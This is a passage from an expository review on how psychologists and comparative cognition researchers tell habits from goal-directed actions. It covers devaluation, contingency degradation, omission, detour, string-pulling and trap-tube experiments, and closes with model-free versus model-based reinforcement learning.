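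The scoring method also misclassified some people as habitual. Someone who pressed once every five seconds in training, and then stopped pressing for the devalued prize, would score only 0.2 if their other pressing stayed the same. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found that some people in their less sensitive group never pressed for the devalued prize during the test. The devaluation ratio used with rats would have avoided this mistake, because it is zero for anyone who presses only for the valued outcome.

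Some researchers recommend measuring how well the devaluation worked on each person and including that measurement in the analysis. Some experimenters also require participants to show, before the test begins, that they have understood the change.

People may still form habits through practice. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training with a game on a mobile app reduced sensitivity to devaluation. The more engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they got more training and more rewards.

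### Detecting a habit directly

A person can also pass a devaluation test despite having a habit. With enough time, people can often stop themselves from responding to a familiar cue, so a self-paced test may miss the habit. Breaking the link between action and outcome doesn't seem to solve this problem, as *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* found after three days of training.

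One remedy is to make people respond before they have time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Hardwick and colleagues. People practised responses to four stimuli, either in a single session or over four days, and the experimenters then changed the correct response to two of the stimuli. When people had very little time to prepare, those with four days of practice made more habitual errors than those with one session. With more time, the difference disappeared.

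When people are hurried, the sign of a habit is an increase in one particular error, repeating the old response. This is more informative than an absence of change. Hurried people also guess, so the old response has to occur more often than other wrong responses. In 2020, Luque and colleagues found a subtler sign of habit in people who responded correctly. They were slower when the outcome had lost its value, and this delay grew with training, but only under time pressure.

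Time pressure doesn't always reveal an effect of training. After the main test in Amsterdam, de Wit and colleagues showed each image for 0.8 seconds and told people to respond only for the snack they preferred. People responded to that snack's image about 22 times out of 27 and to the other image fewer than 3 times. The training groups did not reliably differ. This may be because people only had to hold back a response, whereas Hardwick's participants had to replace one response with another. Du and Haith argue that selecting a response becomes habitual more readily than initiating one.

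Hardwick's test also measures something narrower than a devaluation test does, because it changes which response is correct but leaves the outcome's value unchanged. If a person gives the old response under time pressure, that is good evidence of a link between cue and response. But the same person may have been acting for the outcome whenever there was time to choose.

Newer tasks also have practical problems. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that can produce inflexible responding within about an hour. But the researchers had to exclude about half the participants in one experiment and 30% in another, and they have not yet compared the results with those of other habit tests.

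Turner and Balleine looked for positive evidence that a stimulus controls the response. In their experiment, two levers earned the same food, and a stimulus signalled which one was correct. Wanting the food gave a rat no reason to prefer either lever, so it had to use the stimulus to press the correct one. A goal-directed rat could also do this by treating the stimulus as a sign of which lever would work. Turner and Balleine therefore also required the pressing to be insensitive to devaluation, and it was.

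The second requirement still relies on an absence of change, but the rat's choice of lever helps to rule out confusion, because a thoroughly confused rat would not keep choosing the correct lever. A rat that still liked the food might keep choosing that lever, so experimenters still have to check that the devaluation worked. Turner and Balleine found evidence of goal-directed control when they made one stimulus less informative about what pressing its lever would earn, so the method can detect goal-directed control as well as habit.

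Nebe, Giesen and colleagues measured the effect of repetition in 220 people who practised a task on five consecutive days, with a test on the last. The more often people had chosen an option during training, the more likely they were to choose it in the test and the faster they responded. But people also tend to repeat choices that bring larger rewards, so a result like this is evidence of habit only if the analysis separates how often someone chose an option from the reward they expected from it.

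## Tests that break the link between action and outcome

An animal that presses a lever to get food has less reason to press if the food comes anyway. An experimenter can lower the contingency, ΔP, without changing the food's value. ΔP is the probability of the outcome with the action minus its probability without it.

In *Cortical glutamate and GABA are related to compulsive behaviour*, Biria, Banca and colleagues (2023) showed people a vase on a screen that they could fill with flowers by pressing the space bar. Each block had 120 one-second trials, and a press won 20 pence 60% of the time. In some blocks, people also received money on either 30% or 60% of the trials in which they didn't press.

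| Chance of money with a press | Chance without a press | ΔP | Expected winnings if you always press | Expected winnings if you never press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 0.6 | £14.40 | £0 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.3 | £14.40 | £7.20 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | £14.40 | £14.40 |

Constant pressing earns the same in every block, but the amount a person would get by doing nothing changes. When ΔP is 0.3, a press still adds 6 pence on average, so it makes sense to keep pressing unless the effort is a nuisance. Pressing becomes pointless only when ΔP is zero.

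Both the 30 healthy volunteers and the 31 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) pressed less when they received free money. Their judgements of how far pressing caused the money correlated with how much they pressed. But the free money came in the fourth, fifth, seventh and eighth of eight blocks, so boredom may explain some of the decline. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* reports a similar experiment that reduced this problem by varying the order of most of its blocks between participants.

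Biria and colleagues measured habit by subtracting presses in the ordinary blocks from presses in the blocks with free money. As they note, this score doesn't adjust for how much a person presses overall. Someone who drops from 100 presses to 50 scores −50, while someone who drops from 20 to none scores −20 and so looks more habitual, despite having stopped completely.

### Free food for one of two actions

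Psychologists call this procedure contingency degradation. Hammond published the standard version for rats in 1980. He divided each session into unmarked one-second periods. At first, thirsty rats got water with a small probability in periods when they pressed a lever, and never in other periods. When he also gave water with the same probability in periods without a press, the rats pressed less.

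Each press was as likely to bring water as before, so the decline can't be due to presses losing their reward. The decline is also hard to explain if a reward simply strengthens whatever the animal did just before it, since water still followed presses after the free water was added. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* covers many experiments in which pigeons behaved similarly. The pigeons had learned to peck a key for food, and when food began to come regardless of pecking, their pecking often fell to almost nothing.

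A decline in a single action also has simpler explanations. Free food fills the animal up and keeps it busy at the food tray, and some of it will arrive while the animal is doing something else, which may strengthen that behavior instead. Balleine and Dickinson therefore used the two-action design from devaluation experiments and degraded the contingency for only one action, since fullness or distraction should reduce both actions.

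Halbout, Liu and Ostlund (2016), in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, used this design with grain and chocolate pellets. Suppose the left lever earns grain and the right lever earns chocolate. The rat has a daily session with each lever, and the first press in any second has a 1 in 20 chance of producing that lever's pellet. The experimenters then add free grain to both sessions, with a 1 in 20 chance of a pellet in every second without a press. ΔP falls to 0.05 − 0.05 = 0 for the left lever and grain, but stays at 0.05 − 0 = 0.05 for the right lever and chocolate, because chocolate never comes free. After several days, the rat gets both levers for five minutes with no food, and the experimenters count its presses on each.

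During the sessions with free pellets, the rats pressed both levers less over the days, by about the same amount. With only one lever, this decline would have looked like sensitivity to contingency, which is why the comparison is needed. In the choice test after ten sessions, rats that had earlier received repeated cocaine injections avoided the degraded lever. The ten control rats, which had received only saline, showed no preference.

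These same control rats had already passed an outcome devaluation test, so they knew which lever earned which pellet and were probably not acting out of habit. Halbout and colleagues point out that rats can need many sessions to show an effect of degradation, and that the two pellets they used were very similar. They also describe evidence that the two tests depend on partly different brain processes. Removing dopamine from one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, makes rats insensitive to degraded contingencies but leaves their response to devaluation intact.

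Halbout and colleagues explain the effect of free food as a competition between predictors. If grain often arrives when the rat is just sitting in the box, the rat comes to expect grain whenever it is in the box, and the lever adds less to that expectation. On this account, the rat can behave as if it had calculated ΔP without doing so. This doesn't undermine the test as long as the rat has still learned about pressing and grain, but a rat could be slow to respond to the free food because it is slow to associate the box with grain.

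### When the action cancels the outcome

An experimenter can also make ΔP negative with an omission test, in which the outcome comes only if the subject refrains from the action. If food always comes without the action and never with it, ΔP is 0 − 1 = −1, and an animal that wants the food should stop performing the action.

The best-known case is a pigeon experiment by Brown and Jenkins, described in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*. A key lit up shortly before grain arrived, and the grain came whether or not the pigeon pecked the key. Still, 68 of the 70 birds pecked it at least once in 160 trials, and most first did so between the 20th and 40th trials. Pecking did not reliably appear in control groups, where the light didn't come before food in this way. The pecking is a Pavlovian response, which means that a signal brings it out by predicting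 something important, regardless of what the response achieves.

The pigeons may have thought that pecking the lit key produced the grain. Grain followed each peck, and a bird that never stopped pecking would never find out that it was unnecessary. Williams and Williams tested this in 1969 by cancelling the grain whenever the pigeon pecked the key. The birds kept pecking and lost much of their food. Only one collected more than 90% of the available grain, according to *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, which simulates the experiment. Its typical simulated pigeons lose almost half of the 50 rewards available in each session and don't improve. The simulation combines two learning systems and needed different settings to reproduce the one successful bird, so it is better evidence that two systems could produce this behaviour than that they do so in pigeons.

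The bird may keep pecking because grain still follows the light on trials when it doesn't peck. Those trials renew the bird's association of the light with grain, and with it the urge to peck at the light. If the bird pecked on every trial, grain would never follow the light, and the light should eventually lose its attraction.

Persistence is more informative here than in a devaluation test, where a rat that keeps pressing a lever may still like the food. A pigeon that likes grain has more reason to leave the key alone, because pecking cancels the grain. The pigeon might not have noticed what its pecks were doing, but *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, by Barry Schwartz and Williams, makes this unlikely. Schwartz and Williams gave each pigeon two kinds of trial. A peck at a red key cancelled the food, while a peck at a white key made no difference.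 They matched the frequency of food on white trials to what the bird actually got on red ones, so that both colours predicted food equally well. The pigeons were sensitive to the difference between the keys, so they had apparently learned something about the consequences of pecking, but this wasn't enough to stop them from pecking the red one.

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, ran a similar test on hungry chicks. Photocells tracked each chick along a straight runway, and a motor moved the food cup in the same direction as the chick. For 20 chicks, the cup moved twice as far as the chick did. If one of these chicks stood 20 centimetres from the cup and ran 5 centimetres towards it, the cup moved 10 centimetres away, and the gap grew to 25. If the chick backed away by 5 centimetres instead, the gap shrank to 15, so it had to walk away from the food to reach it.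 For the other 20, the cup moved half as far as the chick did, so they could reach it by walking towards it, but had to walk further than if it had stayed still.

Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup each time. The chicks that had to retreat succeeded on 35% of trials when only the cup moved and on 22% when everything they could see moved with it. The other chicks succeeded on 99% and 94% of trials in the same two conditions. Half of the chicks in the hardest condition never mastered even the nearest starting point, less than 8 centimetres from the cup. When Hershberger switched the motor off at the end, every group reached the food on at least 96% of trials, so the failures weren't due to weak legs or a lack of appetite.

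Some of the chicks learned complicated behaviour, even though they were only a few days old at the start. In the condition where only the cup moved, the chicks first learned to walk to a piece of shiny tape that marked where they and the cup would meet. With practice they began to turn towards the cup too early, and once they had turned they chased it away. The best chick in the hardest condition succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials by shuffling sideways with its head up, looking at the tape above the cup. If it lowered its head in the wrong place, it ran after the cup like the other chicks. This suggests that the chicks could learn a route but couldn't stop themselves from approaching the food once they were facing it.

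Explanations of the chicks' running differ. *Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances* treats it as a Pavlovian tendency to approach food, which the chicks had to overcome. Hershberger thought that a chick intends to see the cup loom larger, and that its legs automatically do whatever normally produces this. On his view, the chick has something like a goal but can't choose a new way to reach it. On either account, the running didn't depend on its effects, so it fails the belief criterion.

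This limits what a devaluation test can establish by itself. Anyone watching would say the chick is after the food, and it would presumably lose interest in the cup if it were not hungry. The salt-deprived rats were drawn to their stick in much the same way. An animal can therefore direct an action at the right object, and perform it more or less as the outcome's value changes, without representing that the action causes the outcome.

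### Adjustment and relearning

Failing an omission test is fairly strong evidence against goal-directed control of that action, but passing one is weaker evidence for it. This is because the subject usually keeps acting for days after the experimenter changes the contingency, and experiences the results. In a devaluation experiment, the rat has to work out what to do before it experiences any bad result of pressing.

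Mannella and colleagues take the usual decline in pressing to mean that an animal continuously updates its association between the action and the outcome, but a much simpler learner would also press less. Such a learner keeps only a running score of how much reward has followed each option, with no record of what the reward was. In Hammond's experiment, a second without a press at first brings no water. Once free water begins, it brings as much water as a second with a press and takes less effort, so the score for waiting catches up and pressing declines. This learner would adapt to omission even more easily, because pressing then brings no reward.

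An extinction test like the one Halbout and colleagues used solves only part of the problem. It prevents free pellets from prompting a rat to press the lever that used to earn them, which would hide what the rat has learned. But by then the rat has already had days to adjust its scores.

Using two foods is more helpful. In the example with free grain, a rat has a 1 in 20 chance of a pellet in every second, whether it presses the left lever, presses the right one or sits still. A learner that tallied pellets without distinguishing grain from chocolate would have no reason to prefer either lever, so a rat that avoids only the left one must be sensitive to which food it gets. However, a rat that eats free grain every day may also avoid the left lever because it has grown tired of grain, which would lower the score for pressing. Experimenters can check for this by offering both foods freely and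 seeing whether the rat still eats them equally.

Another approach is to let the subject relearn, then test what it learned. In *Long-term effects of THC exposure on reward learning and motivated behavior*, the experimenters swapped the foods that two levers produced, so that the lever that had produced sweetened milk now produced pellets, and vice versa. After five days they gave the rats another devaluation test. Both levers had kept delivering food on the same schedule, so a running score would be little help in choosing between them. A rat that avoids the lever that now produces the unwanted food must have learned the new pairing and be using it.

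Experimenters can ask people whether their actions cause an outcome. Participants in *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior* judged after every two-minute block how far their key presses had caused the rewards. People with OCD kept pressing in some conditions although their judgements were normal. Asking can therefore show that someone knows the contingency, but not that this knowledge controls what they do. The evidence about OCD is mixed, since Biria and colleagues found no difference in behaviour between their two groups with a simpler task.

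A change in behavior would be more telling if it came before the subject had any experience of the new arrangement. An experimenter could tell people that money will now come just as often without a press, then count their presses before any free money arrives. A score built up from past payments couldn't have changed by then, so an immediate drop would have to come from what they now believe about pressing. But they might also stop because they think the experimenter wants them to. To check for this, the experimenter could tell a second group that a different prize, which their key doesn't earn, will now come free. If the second group keeps pressing, the announcement alone is a less likely explanation for the first group's drop.

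## Means-end tasks: strings, traps and detours

Means-end tasks require the subject to find a new way to get something it wants, such as walking round a fence or pulling up a string with meat on the end. Suppose a rat has only learned to turn left at a certain corner. If someone blocks its usual corridor, it has no reason to choose one unfamiliar corridor over another. A rat that goes straight down the corridor to the food probably knows where the food is and is using that knowledge to get it.

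This reasoning assumes that the route is new to the rat and that the rat chose it because of where it leads. But the new problem may resemble the old one closely enough for a trained response to work again. The rat may also wander until it finds the food by chance, after which it can repeat the route that worked.

### Latent learning and shortcuts

In 1930, Tolman and Honzik ran rats through a maze once a day for 17 days and counted their errors. One group found food at the end every day, a second never did, and a third found food only from day 11 onwards. Macmillan's *Latent Learning* shows that the first group made steadily fewer errors, while the second improved only a little. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, the third group made as few errors as the first on day 12, after a single meal in the maze. Ormrod (2008) reports that the third group even made fewer errors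 than the first.

Psychologists call this latent learning. The rats had learned their way around without food to reinforce their turns, and most of what they had learned showed only once there was food to find. Habit could still explain the result. The unfed rats' errors fell slightly, so they may have already begun to form the right habits, which food then made stronger or more vigorous. The experiment can't easily exclude this, because the rats never had to do anything new.

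Tolman thought that a rat's knowledge of a maze could be narrow or broad. In a 1948 passage quoted in Mapping as Process' *Cognitive Maps in Bemazed Rats, and Humans*, he describes a narrow "strip map", which connects the rat's position to the goal by a single path, and a comprehensive map, which also covers the surroundings. The two maps produce different behaviour only when something changes. He also suspected that repeating one path too much narrows the map, which resembles the later idea that long practice produces habits.

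One such change is the new starting place that Tolman's followers used. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, describes a plus-shaped maze where rats always start from the north arm and find food in the west arm. They could learn to go to that place or just to turn right. When they start from the south arm instead, turning right takes them east, away from the food. Rats may go west or turn right, depending on factors such as the amount of training and what they can see. The test works because the trained response is now wrong, but a rat that guesses between the two arms will still be right half the time.

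Tolman and two colleagues gave rats many more choices in 1946. The rats learned to cross a platform and follow a long path with several right-angled turns to some food. After five complete runs, the experimenters blocked this path and added 18 straight ones that fanned out from the platform. One of the new paths led almost directly to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 took it. The analysis covered only 12 of the new paths, so about four rats would have taken the shortcut by chance.

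This became a classic demonstration of goal-directed navigation, but the result has replicated poorly. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) covers 13 studies, including the original, that reported 47 experiments with this kind of maze. Animals or people took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments. In 32% they preferred a path right next to the blocked one, and in 26% they had no clear preference.

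The original test also let rats explore before their choice was recorded. Tolman counted a choice only when a rat ran to the end of a path, which took about three and a half minutes on average. Every rat tried the blocked path first and explored more than one of the others before choosing. If a rat chose one of the six shorter paths on the left, the experimenters ignored the choice and let it choose again. The rats might also have simply approached the lamp behind the food, which was the only light in the room. That seems unlikely, since rats in later experiments hardly ever did so, though people in virtual versions of the maze often did.

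The preference for neighbouring paths could be a trained response, because those paths lead in nearly the same direction as the old one, or a sensible attempt to rejoin the old path beyond the block. Duvelle and Grieves tested the second explanation by checking whether animals favoured the neighbouring path more likely to cross the old route, and found that they did not. Even rats that had never been down the original path tended to choose its neighbours, so part of the preference came from the layout of the maze, an effect that experimenters can detect only by testing untrained animals.

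Failing to take the shortcut is weak evidence that an animal doesn't know where the food is. Unfamiliar paths may frighten a rat or make it curious, and in one experiment 53% of the rats never made a final choice. When people did a virtual version of the task, the group that took the shortcut most often was no better than the others at pointing to where the reward had been.

### Detours around a barrier

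Detour experiments usually put food in plain sight behind a fence or a sheet of clear plastic. *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* (Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath, 2017) counts at least 127 such studies on at least 96 species. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler found in the early twentieth century that chimpanzees and dogs usually walked round a wire fence, while chickens often tried to go straight through it.

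In a detour task, the subject has to move away from food that it can see, which many of Hershberger's chicks also failed to do. Many species do better when the barrier is opaque, although the way round is the same. An animal that keeps bumping into clear plastic may therefore know the way round but be unable to stop itself from reaching for the food, or it may never have seen a transparent object before. One popular test addresses the first possibility by training animals to take food from the open ends of an opaque cylinder, then switching to a clear one. This makes failure easier to interpret as a lack of restraint, but it also makes the correct action a trained response.

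Animals can also succeed by accident. An animal might bump into the fence several times, give up, walk away, and find a clear path to the food when it reaches the end of the fence. The psychologist Clark Hull explained improvement over repeated trials in a similar way. He proposed that each failure weakens the tendency to go straight ahead, until the tendency to go round is stronger. To distinguish real solutions from lucky ones, Köhler watched how the animal moved. He thought that an animal with a real solution goes round in one continuous movement, while a lucky one zigzags in front of the barrier until it happens to get a clear view of the food.

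Later experimenters made luck less likely by adding wrong exits and by testing each animal only once. In one design, a chick sees its goal through a barrier, then has to turn its back on it and choose among four compartments, two of which lead there. Kabadayi and colleagues report that chicks do well at this, but so did 22 of 24 robots with no stored map and no internal representation of where the goal was. If each robot had picked at random, the chance of 22 or more successes would have been

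(276 + 24 + 1) / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.00002,

or about one in 56,000. The robots were not lucky. They explored, guided by their sensors and by the shape of the box. Chicks may well do it differently, but their success doesn't prove that they planned the route, even on a first attempt.

With enough practice, a detour can become a habit. Over a century ago, Edward Thorndike found that chickens that had used a detour 75 to 80 times tended to ignore a shortcut when he opened one. Dogs also tend to stick with learned detours. An experimenter can therefore find out what controls a practised detour by removing the need for it. Researchers have since adapted detour tasks for neural networks in a simulated arena called Animal-AI, and for language models in text.

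### Pulling strings

A bird on a perch can get food hanging from a string by pulling the string up with its beak, standing on the slack, and pulling again. Some parrots and members of the crow family do this almost at once. In *String-pulling in the Goffin's cockatoo (Cacatua goffiniana)* (Wakonig, Auersperg and O'Hara, 2021), seven of the 12 cockatoos tested got the food on their first attempt. Some researchers have concluded that such birds work out in advance what pulling will do.

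But the bird can see the meat rise with each pull and stay up when it steps on the string. If the sight of approaching food is itself rewarding, the bird can learn while it pulls, and a single successful trial may contain several rewarded actions. So success on the first trial isn't enough to show that the bird foresaw the result. Its first action is more informative, because nothing in the task has rewarded the bird yet.

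Taylor, Medina and colleagues (2010), in *An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling*, tested this explanation by restricting what 12 wild New Caledonian crows could see. Four began with ten ordinary trials, and three of them got the meat on the first trial. The experimenters then hung the meat below a board with a hole three centimetres wide, so that a crow could see it only from directly above, where it is hard to judge whether something is getting closer.

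These four crows had stepped on the string after about 96% of their pulls in the ordinary task, but after only 56% with the board. Their errors rose tenfold. They made errors in 9% of attempts when they looked down the hole before trying to pull and step, and in 63% when they didn't look. In about a third of their errors, the crows pulled and stepped correctly once and then stopped.

Four other crows were tested on the board without any experience of string pulling. One learned to get the meat by trial and error, first succeeding on its fifth trial, and another pulled the string 188 times without ever stepping on it. The last four crows also had no experience, but a mirror gave them a side view. Two of these solved the problem about as efficiently as the experienced crows.

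The groups were very small. All four experienced crows got worse, but this would happen by chance one time in 16 if each crow were equally likely to get better or worse. The mirror results are also not clear-cut, since one of the successful crows got the meat twice with its back to the mirror. And someone who knows how to thread a needle will still do it badly in dim light, so a drop in performance doesn't prove that the crows had no idea what pulling would do. But it is harder to explain why a crow that expected the next pull to help would stop after one good step. Taylor and colleagues conclude only that feedback may explain string pulling, which seems about right.

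A choice between two strings tests whether a bird knows what pulling will do before it pulls. With meat on one string and a rock on the other, the 12 crows chose the meat 91% of the time. They did nearly as well when the strings slanted. When the strings crossed, so that the one tied directly above the meat led to the rock, their accuracy fell to about chance, with six of the 12 choosing correctly on the first crossed trial. Four crows with patterned strings were right only 32.5% of the time, because they favoured the string above the meat. That preference leads to the meat when the strings hang vertically but to the rock when they cross. It can't be all the crows had learned, though, because it doesn't explain their success with slanted strings. Similarly, Hofmann, Cheke and Clayton (2016), in *Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica) solve multiple-string problems*, conclude that their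 birds relied on the spatial relation between string and reward.

Another approach uses a string with a gap in it. In *Abstract Knowledge in the Broken-String Problem*, eight of 12 great apes and six of eight capuchin monkeys learned to choose the unbroken string when they could see the gap, but the animals did worse when a cover hid it. The successful animals could have been choosing the longer piece of string, so the experimenters also gave them problems in which the correct string was shorter. Chimpanzees, bonobos and capuchins each averaged between 64 and 80 trials to learn the original task, so even the successful animals may have learned to look for a gap without knowing why it mattered.

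A slack string also removes the feedback, because the first pulls only take up the slack without moving the food. *Kea (Nestor notabilis) fail a loose-string connectivity task* explains that a bird that can imagine the effect of pulling should choose the baited string without trial and error. Kea are parrots known for solving problems quickly, so their failure somewhat supports the feedback explanation.

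### The trap tube

The trap tube is a clear horizontal tube with food inside and a hole in the middle that leads to a small trap. The animal pushes the food with a stick. From the correct end, this pushes the food out of the tube, and from the other end, it pushes the food into the trap. In *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)*, Visalberghi and Limongelli gave this problem to four capuchins that already knew how to push food out of a plain tube. Each had 140 trials. Three never did better than chance, but the fourth, Rb, was right 95% of the time in its last 60 trials.

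Rb had learned to put the stick in the end farther from the food. This rule always works when the trap is in the middle of the tube, whichever side the food is on. Suppose the tube is 50 centimetres long, with the trap at 25 and the food at 15. Pushing from the far end, at 50, moves the food away from the trap and out at 0. If the experimenter moves the trap to 10 and leaves the food at 15, pushing from the same end sends the food into the trap. When the experimenters tried an off-centre trap, Rb succeeded on only 20% of trials. This is strong evidence that Rb was following the rule, because a confused animal should have succeeded about half the time.

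In *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995) found that two chimpanzees did better and didn't depend on the distance rule. They took this as a sign that the chimpanzees understood how the tool affected the food. But *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* points out that the chimpanzees could have used another rule, pushing the food away from the trap. This rule works wherever the trap is, so moving the trap can't show whether the chimpanzees were following it.

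Experimenters therefore turned the tube upside down, which puts the trap above the food and makes it harmless. They reasoned that an animal that understands the trap should stop avoiding it, while one that follows a rule will keep avoiding it. Rb kept avoiding it, and so did a chimpanzee named Megan, who put the stick in the end farther from the food on 39 of 40 trials. Her experimenters took this to mean that she didn't understand the trap.

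When ten students tried a similar task with sweets in opaque tubes, they did almost the same thing. They avoided working traps every time they could. When the traps were harmless and the sweet was nearer one end, they still pushed from the farther end on 36 of 40 trials. They also did so on 16 of 20 trials when the tube had no trap, which suggests they preferred to push the sweet the shorter distance. When the sweet was in the middle of a tube with harmless traps, they used each end equally often.

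In another experiment, 19 students looked at drawings of a table with two rakes, each of which could pull in a reward. One side of the table had a hole outside the reward's path. Fifteen students in one version and 16 in another still chose the side without the hole, even though they knew what holes do. Most explained that this made losing the reward less likely.

This makes avoidance of the inverted trap weak evidence of ignorance. If people who understand traps use the farther end 90% of the time, and an animal that follows a rule does so 97.5% of the time, then the animal is only 0.975 / 0.9 ≈ 1.08 times as likely as the people to make that choice on a given trial. An animal that stops avoiding the harmless trap has at least noticed a change, but it may only have found the upside-down tube unfamiliar. Avoiding a harmless trap has no penalty, so even an animal that understands the trap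 has little reason to stop. The off-centre trap is a better control because the distance rule loses the food there, which gives anyone who understands the trap a reason to abandon the rule.

### Transfer to problems that look different

In 2006, Amanda Seed and colleagues gave rooks a tube with a working trap on one side of the food and a harmless trap on the other. In one version, the harmless trap had a cover on top, so the food slid across it. In another, it had no bottom, so the food fell through and the rook could eat it. Seven of eight rooks learned to avoid the working trap.

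The experimenters then removed that trap and put the two harmless ones in the same tube. In one test they blocked the ends of the tube, so the rook could get the food only through the bottomless trap. In the other they lowered the tube to the surface below, so food that fell into the bottomless trap stayed there and the rook had to move it across the covered one. Only one rook solved both tests, which it could not have done by avoiding the familiar trap or by always preferring one of the remaining two.

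Transfer often fails in apes too. *Transfer of the Nonmatch-to-Goal rule in Monkeys across Cognitive Domains* describes an experiment in which four species of great ape learned about one trap problem but couldn't apply what they had learned to another that worked the same way. The experimenters couldn't tell whether the apes had failed to understand the traps or to see that the two problems were alike.

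Povinelli and Henley (2020) object to transfer tests in general. They argue that researchers assume a new problem looks similar enough to the old one for the animal to make sense of it, but different enough that only higher-order reasoning will solve it. Researchers have no principled way to tell when a problem meets both conditions. This objection is serious when one successful transfer is treated as proof of understanding, but weaker when the experimenter names a particular rule, such as pushing from the farther end, and builds a problem in which that rule gives the wrong answer. Success then excludes that rule, though it may not exclude others.

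### Knowing how and wanting to

An animal can fail any of these tasks because it doesn't know how to get the food, doesn't want it, or finds the action awkward. Taylor's crows chose meat over a rock in about nine trials out of ten, so lack of appetite doesn't explain their trouble with crossed strings. Awkwardness may explain some failures with the trap tube. Mulcahy and Call, in *How great apes perform on a modified trap-tube task*, suggest that having to push food away may hide what apes know, because primates find this particularly hard. Great apes did better with a wider tube that let them pull the food towards them. *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool-Use Is Removed* (2009) found that having to use a tool also had a large effect on chimpanzees' success, and that they seemed to have learned what the parts of the apparatus did.

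These effects are one reason the trap tube has lost favour as a test of what animals understand. *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances* also lists the adults who failed the critical controls and the many animals that never learned the task.

An animal that wants food and can perform the action needed to get it may still not think of doing so. In *Comparing the Performances of Apes (Gorilla gorilla, Pan troglodytes, Pongo pygmaeus)*, apes could get a peanut out of a tube by adding water until it floated up. The chimpanzees and gorillas at Leipzig seemed interested in the peanut, but none of them got it. Of 24 chimpanzees at a sanctuary, nine added water and five of those got the peanut. The Leipzig chimpanzees did as well as the sanctuary chimpanzees when the experimenters gave them a new water dispenser. The Leipzig chimpanzees may have been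 so used to drinking from the old dispenser that they didn't see it as a source of water for anything else.

A subject that solves the problem may still be working for something other than the obvious reward. The students with the trap tube pushed out every sweet they could, but the experimenters suspected that they were mostly following instructions and cared little about the sweets. An experimenter could test this by letting students eat their fill of sweets before giving them a new kind of tube. If they work just as hard to get the sweets out, they probably have some other reason.

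## What a learner must compute to pass

The belief and desire criteria specify what a goal-directed action depends on, but not how a brain or a machine could produce that dependence. *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) draws on reinforcement learning to propose that habits come from model-free learning and goal-directed actions from model-based choice. In model-free learning, the learner stores a value for each action based on past reward, without predicting what the action leads to. In model-based choice, it predicts each action's consequences and values them at the moment of choosing.

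### Stored values and predicted consequences

A model-free learner keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, as an estimate of the total reward to come. In a common version, it corrects this number after every action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old value. Here r is the reward the action just brought, s′ is the situation it led to, and maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the best action a′ available there. As before, γ makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the stored value. The part in brackets is the prediction error, or how much better things turned out than the stored value implied.

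A model-based learner calculates the value when it needs it:

Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [U(s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

P(s′ | s, a) is the learner's estimate of the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and U(s′) is what the outcome in s′ is worth to it now. The Σ sums over all the situations that could come next. The learner computes Q(s′, a′) by applying the same formula to the next step, and repeats this until the end of the task. Daw and colleagues separate which outcome a place holds from what that outcome is worth, so a rat that has just filled up on pellets can value them less without relearning where they are.

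Suppose a rat at a junction can turn left, through room L, to food A, or right, through room R, to food B. Food A is worth 10 to the rat and food B is worth 6. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.5, and let all stored values start at 0. On the rat's first trip to the left, the food raises the value of walking on through room L from 0 to 5. The value of turning left stays at 0, because the value of walking on was still 0 when the rat entered the room. On the second trip, the value of turning left rises to 2.5 and the value of walking on rises to 7.5. After many trips each way, both values on the left are close to 10 and both on the right are close to 6.

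Away from the maze, the experimenter now makes food A worthless. A model-based rat calculates 0 for left and 6 for right, and turns right. A model-free rat still has 10 stored for left, because nothing has happened at the junction to correct it, so it turns left. If it could eat food A during the test, its stored value for left would be 10 after one trip, 7.5 after two and 5 after three, so it would switch to the right only after the third trip.

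The same arithmetic makes latent learning hard to explain with stored values. Tolman and Honzik's rats made few errors after a single meal in the maze, but in this version of model-free learning, one meal changes only the value of the last step. Other versions also update the values of several earlier steps at once, though only along the path the rat has just taken, including its wrong turns.

Model-based choice is flexible but takes a lot of computation. With two options at each of 20 steps, there are more than a million (2²⁰) paths to compare. A learner can ignore most of them but may miss something important. Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain therefore uses both model-based choice and stored values, and follows whichever is less uncertain. Early in training, the model-based system is more accurate because it makes better use of a few experiences. Stored values improve with practice,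 while errors in prediction build up with each step the learner looks ahead. This would explain why practice promotes habits, why having several actions and foods tends to prevent them, and why actions close to the food stay goal-directed longest.

Their theory also explains incentive learning in a new way. After a single bout of illness, a rat that hasn't tasted the food again is unsure how bad the food has become, and because of this uncertainty the habit system controls its behavior. If so, disabling the habit system should make the rat press the lever less even if it hasn't tasted the food again, whereas the standard account predicts no such effect. Daw and colleagues concede that an older theory better explains why interval schedules promote habits.

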